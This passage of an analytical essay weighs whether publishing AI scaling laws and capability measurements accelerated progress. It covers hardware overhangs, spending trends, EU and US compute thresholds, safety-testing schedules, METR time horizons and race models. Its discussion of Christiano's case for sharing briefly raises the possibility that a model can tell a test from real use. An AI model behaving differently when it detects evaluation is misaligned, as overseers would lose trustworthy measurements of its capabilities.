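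Christiano's estimate of 0.5 was for language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. He thought that if companies spent billions on larger models and only millions on agents, they would leave behind "dry tinder", easy improvements that somebody would make all at once when they eventually invested in agents. Making these improvements early would leave fewer for later.

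He thought the same applied, to some extent, to most AI investment in 2023. If AI companies bought every available graphics chip, they could train bigger models the next year. They would then have to wait for TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, to make more chips before the next increase, and the increase after that would require new factories.

But g can't be positive for every kind of progress. Speeding up everything by one day brings powerful AI forward by exactly one day, so the average g is zero. Christiano thought g was probably positive for software and for investment specific to machine learning, and well below zero for making more or better chips. If g were −0.5, a one-day speed-up would bring powerful AI forward by a day and a half, and at v = 2 the trade would lose two days' worth of value. A scaling-laws paper could therefore do some good if it led companies to use idle chips, and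 harm if it led them to pay for new chip factories.

The value of v also depends on the date. In the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Christiano said that faster progress had probably changed from good to bad sometime around GPT-3. He suggested that if GPT-3 had arrived in 2010, the field might have reached its 2023 level by 2018, but further scaling would have been slower and people would have had more time to respond. Conjecture put the turning point at GPT-2 or a similar event. The scaling-laws paper came out between the two models, in the period they disagree about. By either date, the transformer paper and the first RLHF paper came early enough for a speed-up to have been good, while the 2022 papers came too late.

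### Whether early progress slows later progress

Conjecture objected that closing an overhang *is* discovering capabilities faster, which safety researchers should avoid. Rohin Shah replied that this was Christiano's point. An early discovery leaves less time for safety research but also a smaller overhang, and the question is which effect is larger. Conjecture also argued that early gains compound, but that can't settle the question, since compounding alone doesn't shift dates by more than the original gain.

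Christiano's argument has a more serious problem if early success raises the rate of progress. A striking result attracts money, customers and talented staff, who produce further results. Second Thoughts describes this cycle at OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that it helped both companies stay ahead of richer rivals. Christiano had heard the claim that early acceleration builds momentum and so leads to more acceleration later. He thought theory and the previous ten years of AI both suggested the opposite, but he did not set out his analysis. In the unpublished AI Impacts data on other technologies, a large advance did not seem to change the later rate of progress, which suggests that g is near zero. That would rule out most of the compounding, but also most of the later slowdown that Christiano expected to offset early acceleration.

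Another participant in the Conjecture discussion listed the conditions under which closing an overhang would clearly be good: somebody would almost certainly close it anyway, nobody would spend more money because of the impressive results or learn anything from them that led to further advances, and the overhang would not be the only remaining barrier to dangerous AI. The participant imagined a button that instantly does half of all the remaining research, then stops progress for as long as that research would have taken. Powerful AI would arrive on the same date, but safety researchers would have much better models to work with during the pause.

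The 2020 papers don't meet these conditions, because GPT-3 prompted other projects that developers learned from. The papers could still have done more good than harm, but showing that would require an estimate. A commenter on Christiano's post about sharing information similarly argued that people who work on agents today use up some easy improvements but also learn how to get more out of the stronger models that come later.

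There are few examples of overhangs in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event halted progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and two years of very rapid gains brought speeds almost back to the old trend.

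One likely reason for the lack of examples is that a technology's inputs improve more slowly when an important customer stops buying. Suppose that, in the fourfold growth example, chips and money for large training runs would grow only 1.5-fold a year without demand from AI. After three years, the sudden jump would be about 3.4-fold instead of 64-fold. The field would have far less compute than if it had started early, so keeping scaling secret would have meaningfully delayed progress.

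But AI Impacts was studying bans and other interruptions, and a ban can scare off investors and students in a way that ignorance doesn't. It also noted that losing demand from a technology matters less when that technology is a small part of the market for its inputs, as racing cars are for jet engines. AI was closer to that position in 2020, when gamers bought most graphics chips, than it is now.

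### Whether people would use the later time

The other half of the calculation, v, depends on how much people do with the time they get back. Christiano thought most safety research done in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, because researchers could by then study models that behaved dangerously. He also thought governments responded mainly to what AI could already do, and that one extra day for policy work in 2023 was much better than two extra days a few years earlier.

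This assumes that more people will work on the problem as it becomes more urgent. Christiano considered the objection that most useful policy research comes from a small group of altruists, who may not work any harder when AI becomes more capable. He didn't find the objection very plausible, since both the amount and the quality of such research had risen. AI systems may also do much of the later safety research, which would make each later day more productive. But they would also speed up AI development, making a lost day harder to recover, and Christiano thought the two effects cancelled out.

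The April 2023 post *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* argues that acceleration is justified if it makes society adapt enough. Its main example is Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that got people to take faked pictures more seriously and, in the post's view, posed little danger itself. A commenter agreed that this would be an excellent strategy if everyone knew exactly which level of AI was too dangerous and could stop just before it, but added that nobody knows where that level is and that people lack the coordination to stop there.

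Conjecture had a similar worry and compared each advance to rolling a die, because no theory can tell developers which capabilities are safe in which model. Time regained after a catastrophe is worthless. If there were a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe before the half day came back, its expected value would fall from 1 to 0.9, and Christiano's trade would become slightly bad. His argument therefore works best for modest advances made while the danger is still clearly some way off.

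### What happened to spending after 2020

Spending growth at the largest technology companies did not speed up soon after the scaling laws were published in 2020. According to the chart site Voronoi, capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta rose from $23.8 billion in 2015 to $94.2 billion in 2020 and $224 billion in 2024, or about 32 per cent a year before 2020 and 24 per cent a year afterwards. This suggests that publication did not quickly set off the growth in spending, at least among these companies.

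The faster growth came later. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that capital spending by the same four companies and Oracle has grown 70 per cent a year since March 2023. It reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025 and would reach $770 billion in 2026 on that trend. (Epoch AI includes new finance leases, so its totals are not directly comparable with Voronoi's.)

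AI was such a small part of these companies' spending in 2020 that a large increase in AI spending could be hidden in the totals. The compute for the whole GPT-3 project cost about 0.05 per cent of what the four companies spent that year. But the compute used to train the best models doesn't show a sudden acceleration either. GPT-4 took about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 34 months later, so compute grew roughly 4.3-fold a year, close to the earlier trend.

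After GPT-3's release, Gwern predicted that it would probably not start an arms race, and for about two years he was mostly right. Some developers spent millions of dollars on similar models, but spending reached tens of billions only after ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) says that predictable scaling and the appearance of useful capabilities together drive rapid development. The dates suggest that useful capabilities mattered more to investors, who could have read about predictable scaling from January 2020.

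If most investors ignored the papers, publishing them can't have reduced the investment overhang much. American companies' cash was at its highest relative to their capital spending a year after the scaling-laws paper. But if investors ignored the papers, critics also can't blame them for most of the boom, although it might have come later without them.

The boom drew heavily on existing slack. Chipmakers could switch factories from other products to AI chips, and Second Thoughts says the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. That may be too high, since the same article says capacity doubles every seven months, which would give only about 170-fold growth by May 2026. Even that is far more than new factories alone could have supplied in that time. Companies have also drawn down the cash they held in 2021, partly to pay for data centres.

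By 2026 much of this slack was gone. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins chips and memory into one unit. An analyst cited by Second Thoughts expects AI to take more than half of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027. Rental prices for four-year-old AI chips have been rising, although such chips normally get cheaper as they age. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them.

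OpenAI and Anthropic can still expand by using a larger share of the world's AI chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects this to become harder within a few years, when their growth may depend more directly on how many chips the world produces. Growth in spending is limited too. The five largest spenders made up 13 per cent of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30 per cent in 2025, and analysts expect 52 per cent by 2028, according to S&P Global. Their share could not double again after that, so their spending could keep growing quickly only if total spending grew too.

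Christiano predicted that shortages like these would follow a rush to buy chips, and they suggest that an earlier boom would have slowed down earlier. But the boom is also paying for new factories, and AI companies' success is attracting more money. Without it, chipmakers would have built less capacity for AI, and a later boom would have had less capacity available. The time given back is therefore probably greater than zero for the first few years of spending, which mostly used spare capacity, and smaller or even negative for spending that adds new capacity. No one has measured the net effect, so Christiano's 0.5 remains a guess.

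The case for closing a hardware overhang early was stronger in 2020 than it is in 2026. AI companies now buy so much of the world's advanced chip production that a slowdown in AI would also slow the growth in chips, leaving fewer available for a sudden jump in capability. That reasoning doesn't apply to unused capability in existing models, because a method for getting much more out of them could be used on every AI chip already running. The more chips there are when somebody finds such a method, the larger the jump could be.

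## What public scaling laws gave to safety work and regulation

Besides helping rivals, published scaling laws let outside researchers estimate what a planned model might be able to do and gave governments a reason to treat training compute as a warning sign. The European Union now uses compute to identify models that need extra safety work. But developers could have used the laws for safety without publishing them, and governments acted so slowly that a two-year delay in publication would probably have made little difference to them.

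### Forecasts from chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days. It can train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, some 15 times GPT-4's estimated total. Under the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, that increase would raise an MMLU-Pro score, corrected for guessing, from 50 to about 72 per cent. Anyone who knows how many chips the company will use can make this forecast before training starts.

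Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this appealed to governments. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which officials can track. Scaling laws give officials a rough idea of how big an advance to expect, so they can prepare for it and leave smaller companies alone. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 on similar reasoning: a country that can't get enough chips can't train the largest models.

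Secrecy has made outsiders' forecasts harder, since most well-known commercial models come without a published compute figure, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out.

### Testing before a run ends

Developers have better information, which OpenAI used to forecast both GPT-4's loss and its success at programming. The programming forecast is more useful to safety staff, because loss alone tells them little about what a model can do. OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and found that the average fell as a power of compute, C:

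average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

Suppose the average is 3.0 for a model trained with a thousandth of the planned compute, and falls by a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. It will be about 1.5 for the full-sized model, so the typical pass rate will rise from one in 20 to more than one in five. If the problems were steps in a cyberattack, the developer would know to arrange tests and security before the model existed. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a developer who estimates compute in advance can also protect a large model from theft during training.

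Developers also used compute to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities, under policies called safety frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI planned to test after every twofold increase. In 2024 DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, these intervals are about six months for Anthropic, three for OpenAI and eight for DeepMind. All three companies have since revised their frameworks.

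By OpenAI's 2020 formula, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the loss by less than 7 per cent, so the triggers respond to quite small improvements. But they can still leave a long gap between tests near the end of a run. If a model will use 64 times the effective compute of its predecessor, fourfold steps call for tests after a sixteenth of the run, after a quarter, and at the end, so three-quarters of the training takes place between the last two tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy also called for tests every three months, mainly to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

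### From 10²⁵ operations to legal duties

The EU's AI Act writes the link between compute and capability into law. Recital 111 describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Heim and Koessler argue that more compute lowers a model's loss, a lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, either through misuse or because more people rely on it. None of these links is exact, so they consider compute a very crude proxy for risk. They still recommend it as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test, and can't easily reduce it without making the model worse.

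Under the legal rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, meaning it could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale.

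Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold. A developer can also estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the fraction of full speed achieved. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which matters only for models close to the threshold.

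According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, so the Commission could hear about a model before it has been trained. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable or influential.

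Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, *Article 55* requires its developer to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents and possible remedies;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

These duties have applied since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand access to a model, require safety measures, fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or have the model withdrawn, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026 but left the duties for the largest models in place, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

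### The higher American threshold

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Notify the government, report on security and test results |
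| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the order as having a higher threshold and lighter duties than the EU's rules. The threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it was aimed at the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three months later, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 publicly available models had passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but only two had passed the order's threshold of 10²⁶.

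The state laws use other criteria besides compute. California reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares small companies that pass the compute threshold as chips get cheaper. Using fairly optimistic 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million and 10²⁵ cost $7 million.

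### Where compute misleads

Regulators worry about particular abilities, but compute predicts any one ability less well than it predicts average performance across many tasks. Erben and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, on which models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80 per cent. Fine-tuning on carefully made synthetic examples later raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent more compute. An ability can also decline as models grow and then improve. OpenAI's models did worse as they grew on a test of whether they judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

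Some dangerous models may also be small. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein predictor, took about 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total, and that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. The AI Act's threshold was not meant to cover such specialized models, so governments need other rules for them.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. DeepSeek's R1 outperformed GPT-4 but used less than half the compute that would have put it over the EU's threshold, which GPT-4 exceeded. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model just below the threshold in late 2026 can match one that would have needed 27 times as much compute three years earlier. The EU would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with the same capabilities.

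Yet Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, because they want the Commission to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. The two proposals serve different purposes. A government should raise the threshold as the frontier advances if it wants early warning of new dangers, but to control a known danger it has to lower the threshold and supervise far more developers.

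The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The July amendments left the threshold at 10²⁵.

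Reasoning models cause a different problem. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much. Within a year, Erben and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had spent about 20 per cent of R1's compute on later training. The AI Act counts that compute, but not the compute a finished model uses to think before it answers. Longer thinking greatly improved o1's maths scores, but it would not bring a model closer to the threshold.

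Caputo warned that if pre-training stopped being the main source of progress, many more companies might reach the frontier, leaving regulators with too many to watch. That hasn't happened so far, since the companies with the most chips still lead. So the threshold still identifies most frontier developers, though it has become a worse guide to what their models can do.

### What depended on publication

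Developers' own forecasts and test schedules depended least on the publication of scaling laws. OpenAI had the laws before it published them, and several of the people who worked on them later founded Anthropic. DeepMind might have needed longer to work them out, but it had the staff and chips to do so.

Governments needed the formulas less than the conclusion that larger training runs predictably produced better models. The AI Act's threshold doesn't depend on any particular exponent, and OpenAI could have shared that conclusion with officials in confidence. Developers have been giving information to the Commission's AI Office in this way since 2025, and the Act protects their trade secrets. But in 2020 no major government had an office for testing frontier models. Britain and the United States set up theirs in 2023. Legislators would also have found it hard to defend a public law with evidence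 that neither companies nor independent experts could check.

Open publication mattered most for finding mistakes. DeepMind corrected OpenAI's rule for dividing a compute budget, and outside researchers then found a faulty fit in DeepMind's paper. A government with a private copy of the 2020 laws might have relied on OpenAI's error for years. Outsiders also used published results to estimate how quickly algorithms improve, which regulators need to know when they revise a threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use scaling laws to investigate any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Regulators could do this with confidential data, but public scaling laws let other people check whether the suspicion is reasonable.

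The benefits came late. The first chip controls followed the January 2020 paper by 33 months, the American order by 45, the AI Act's duties for large models by 67 and its fines by 79. Without the paper, they probably would not have come much later. EU negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT, when GPT-3 and GPT-4 had already made the value of larger models obvious. A scaling-laws paper published in 2022 would still have given policy researchers more than a year to prepare. The effect on the chip controls is less certain because they came before ChatGPT, but officials could have learned from GPT-3 that the best models took enormous amounts of compute.

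Rivals could use the scaling laws immediately, so any acceleration began in 2020. Most of the benefits to regulation came in 2023 or later and didn't require publication that early. The acceleration was probably only a few months, so even a modest benefit could have made up for it, but that benefit is unlikely to have come from regulation. Independent forecasters are more likely to have gained from early publication, since in 2020 they had little other evidence that models would keep improving so predictably.

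## Deciding whether to publish findings that forecast AI progress

OpenAI's scaling laws helped people predict how fast AI capabilities would grow. Researchers now produce several kinds of findings that do this, and they have to weigh how much publishing each one would help rivals against how much it would inform everyone else. Publishing is easiest to justify when a finding helps people predict where AI is heading without revealing how to get there, but even a forecast alone can speed up rivals who had doubted what it predicts.

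### What the new measurements tell people

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. If t is the human time for a task, h the horizon and p the model's chance of success, the usual assumption is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

A model with β = 1 and a four-hour horizon has a 50 per cent chance of completing a four-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour one. METR's chart showed the horizon doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

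A chart of how long a task AI models can complete doesn't show a rival how to train a model, and the rival could collect the same data by testing released models. The chart might still help it persuade investors. A government learns that models that can now do half a day's work might do several days' work in a year, which is easier to act on than a forecast of loss.

The forecast may be wrong, though, and published measurements can lower expectations as well as raise them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter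 horizons on real research tasks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that METR had asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the tests useful.

Measurements of AI doing AI research are more sensitive. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with great uncertainty, and saw no major obstacle to further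 progress over the next 12 months.

If Anthropic publishes a finding that using AI heavily seems to help its research, governments can use it to judge how little time they may have. Rivals learn little from the finding, because most of them already believed that using AI this way helps. They would learn much more from the details of how Anthropic uses AI in its research.

Scaling laws for reinforcement learning predict how much a reasoning model will improve with more reinforcement learning. A government can use them to estimate how much a developer might improve a model after pre-training, but a rival developer can use them to decide whether a larger run is worth paying for. The papers that report these laws often also explain how to do the training.

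### Christiano's case for sharing

Paul Christiano made the fullest case for publishing measurements in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He thought developers who underestimate their models will spend too little on security and other precautions. Even careful developers may fail if, for example, they wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of what AI can do.

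His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities are five to ten times the harm from acceleration. He thought realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of per cent. If the risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent and better understanding cuts it by a fifth, or two percentage points, his ratio implies that acceleration would add back only 0.2 to 0.4 points.

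He gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. People who wanted to build AI quickly were already working hard enough to run short of chips and trained staff, so getting more people excited would speed up progress less and less. People who worked with language models already had a good sense of what the models could do, so published measurements would mostly inform outsiders. He also expected slower progress later to make up for part of any time lost, according to his overhang argument.

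The second reason fits 2023 better than 2020. GPT-3 seems to have changed minds even among insiders, the researchers at Google and DeepMind. By 2023 every leading company believed in scaling, and another measurement of an existing model was unlikely to have a similar effect. Christiano's ratio also covers information about existing models, including small improvements in agent design that researchers can't easily separate from their test results, but it doesn't obviously apply to a new training method.

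### What other safety specialists thought

Christiano believed that most safety researchers agreed with him, and said he would become more sceptical if most did not. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected some evidence on this in 2023. She wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this to bring advanced AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh the harm.

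Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. She wanted to avoid the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member of a group does something that most of the others would have stopped. Thirty replied. Leaving aside other uses for the money, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts were more divided, with 16 in favour and 11 torn.

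Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47 would still have supported it. A bigger problem is that Cotra picked the 47 herself, although she tried to include different schools of thought. One critic objected that she was known to influence funding in the field, that the survey was not anonymous, and that her email began by saying she wanted to launch the programme. Cotra was also married to Christiano, who ran the parent organization of ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR. She disclosed this and barred ARC Evals from applying.

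Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was among the four with no idea. He thought tests might miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. He also saw no workable plan for what to do once a test found a dangerous capability, and would have preferred to set hard limits on capabilities immediately. These objections challenge Christiano's estimate of the benefits. If only a tenth of the expected precautions followed, benefits five to ten times as large as the downsides would shrink to between half as large and equally large.

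Oliver Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on whether the grants would pay for measuring capabilities or creating them. He thought fine-tuning runs costing less than $1 million were probably good, but spending $5 million to train frontier models in a wide range of game environments seemed bad to him.

Soares's worry is still hard to dismiss. After METR's report on Anthropic, Cotra, who was by then at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The finding will be worth much more if Anthropic or a government acts on it.

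### When knowing a rival's strength is dangerous

Measurements also tell competitors how close they are to each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a mathematical model of how this affects safety. Two states race to build a powerful military technology. Each has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is k = x − s. The probability that the first state wins is

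P = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is near zero, luck decides the winner, and when it is very large, the slightest lead is enough to win. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both states with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures how much the loser minds losing.

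If the states are equally capable, both choose full safety, and η is 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one then cuts its safety to 0.9 while the other does not, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 52.5 per cent when m is 1, and to 73 per cent when m is 10. Allowing for the risk of disaster, the cut lowers its expected payoff to 0.52 when m is 1, but raises it to 0.68 when m is 10 and the race is more decisive.

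Telling the states about each other's capabilities reduces competition if they are far apart, because the leader feels secure and the laggard has little to gain, but it leads both to cut safety if they are close. In the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full safety, while a lead of 0.09 reduces safety to 0.1, which means a 90 per cent chance of disaster if the leader wins.

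In the main simulation of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information was safer than private information when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above it. They illustrate the pattern with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Lower risk: South Africa's nuclear programme | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | Higher risk: the space race | Lower risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

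In the missile race, for example, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because its inventors chose them.

The leading AI developers are only months apart, so public information does harm if the race is decisive. A good scaling law may also make the race more decisive, because each developer can use it to predict how much more capability its money will buy. Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take, and it sharply increased its spending. But the model assumes that decisiveness is fixed and known to both sides, so it can't be used to estimate how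 much harm such a forecast would do. In a summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying heavily on any single model, including theirs.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that could each stop developing a dangerous technology. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before the risk outweighs the profit. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. But when the firms only partly trust each other, finding out somewhat faster can make the outcome worse, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. This suggests that the most useful thing to publish is evidence of whether a developer is still training larger models.

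Charts of released models are poor evidence of a firm's current internal capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical study, assumes that outsiders see these capabilities only after a delay. There is also some experimental evidence that laggards do not simply give up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind encouraged players to choose unsafe development over safe development.

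### Precedents for restraint

Nuclear physicists faced a similar choice. American scientists began concealing their results on fission around 1940, once a bomb seemed more likely to work. The secrecy was incomplete, and spying probably sped up the Soviet programme by a year or two, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount.

AI researchers have usually published their conclusions but withheld details. In August 2023, ARC Evals described how it had tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts and the agents' design. Christiano thought ARC Evals should eventually share considerably more.

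Anthropic did something similar with METR's 2026 report. It had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. The public therefore saw the forecast without much of the evidence behind it, and METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should.

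Redacting a report is a reasonable way to handle a finding whose supporting evidence would help rivals, but Anthropic decided what to remove while preparing to sell shares to the public. An official with access to the full report could check whether the company had hidden more than it needed to.

### Questions for a new finding

The papers from 2017 to 2022 suggest four questions to ask before publishing:

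- Does the finding change beliefs, as GPT-3 did, or supply a method, as the chain-of-thought paper did?
- Who lacks it? The InstructGPT paper was less use to Anthropic and DeepMind, which already knew how to do RLHF, than to companies further behind.
- How long until others find it? Several groups found chain-of-thought prompting before Google published it, but OpenAI's rule for dividing a compute budget went uncorrected for 26 months.
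- Can the researchers publish the forecast without the recipe, as OpenAI did with GPT-4?

A forecast of AI progress is safest to publish when rivals already believe it. Withholding the training method doesn't always protect a lead. OpenAI didn't publish how it trained o1, but DeepSeek and Moonshot released their own reasoning models about four months later.

### Applying them to reinforcement learning

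Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published a forecast and a recipe together. The forecast is a curve for the share of maths problems a model solves, R, after training with compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves at the start, and A is the ceiling that share approaches. C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 30 per cent, A is 61 per cent, B is 2 and C_mid is 4,000 GPU-hours. The model will solve about 55 per cent of the problems after 8,000 GPU-hours and 59 per cent after 16,000. A developer that has fitted the curve can see that training beyond 16,000 GPU-hours will add at most two points, and can look for a method with a higher ceiling instead.

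Khatri's team, which included researchers at Meta, tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the rest. The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, and its results closely followed the prediction.

The recipe, ScaleRL, combines methods that others had already published. One of them, which MiniMax had used, makes the calculations in the model's final layer more precise, and in one test it raised the performance ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. When the researchers removed components from the finished recipe one at a time, most versions reached about the same ceiling but learned less efficiently. Withholding one component would therefore have done little to slow a rival.

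The forecast probably changed few beliefs at the leading companies. OpenAI had published its o1 charts a year earlier and, as Khatri and colleagues note, then used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. The paper was more useful to people choosing between methods, especially academics and small companies that couldn't afford to test each one at full scale. The study took just over 400,000 GPU-hours, so a company with 1,000 similar chips could repeat it in about 17 days.

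Others would probably have produced a similar forecast within months. That same year, another group published a study of how reinforcement learning scales in maths. By October 2026, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had cited further results from Meta and academic researchers. Meta's results are not independent evidence, because its staff had worked on the 2025 paper.

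The benefit to governments is limited so far. Cheng and colleagues fitted the curve to 200 steps of training and continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions were reliable in maths but less so in coding and planning. An official worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a curve for maths problems, and a forecast that covers one doubling of compute may not hold for a tenfold increase. Still, outsiders could find these limits only because the curve was public.

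Khatri's team could have published the forecast without its best recipe. It could have demonstrated the forecast with MiniMax's training method, which was already public and which the team found also followed the curve predicted for it. Forecasters would still have gotten most of the value, but followers would not have gotten the improved recipe, which may have saved them a few weeks of experiments.

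On this evidence, publishing the curve was justified, while publishing the recipe was harder to justify but probably did little harm. The answer would have been different in early 2024, before o1, because every rival would have learned from the same curve, even without the recipe, that reinforcement learning was worth far more compute than they were spending on it.
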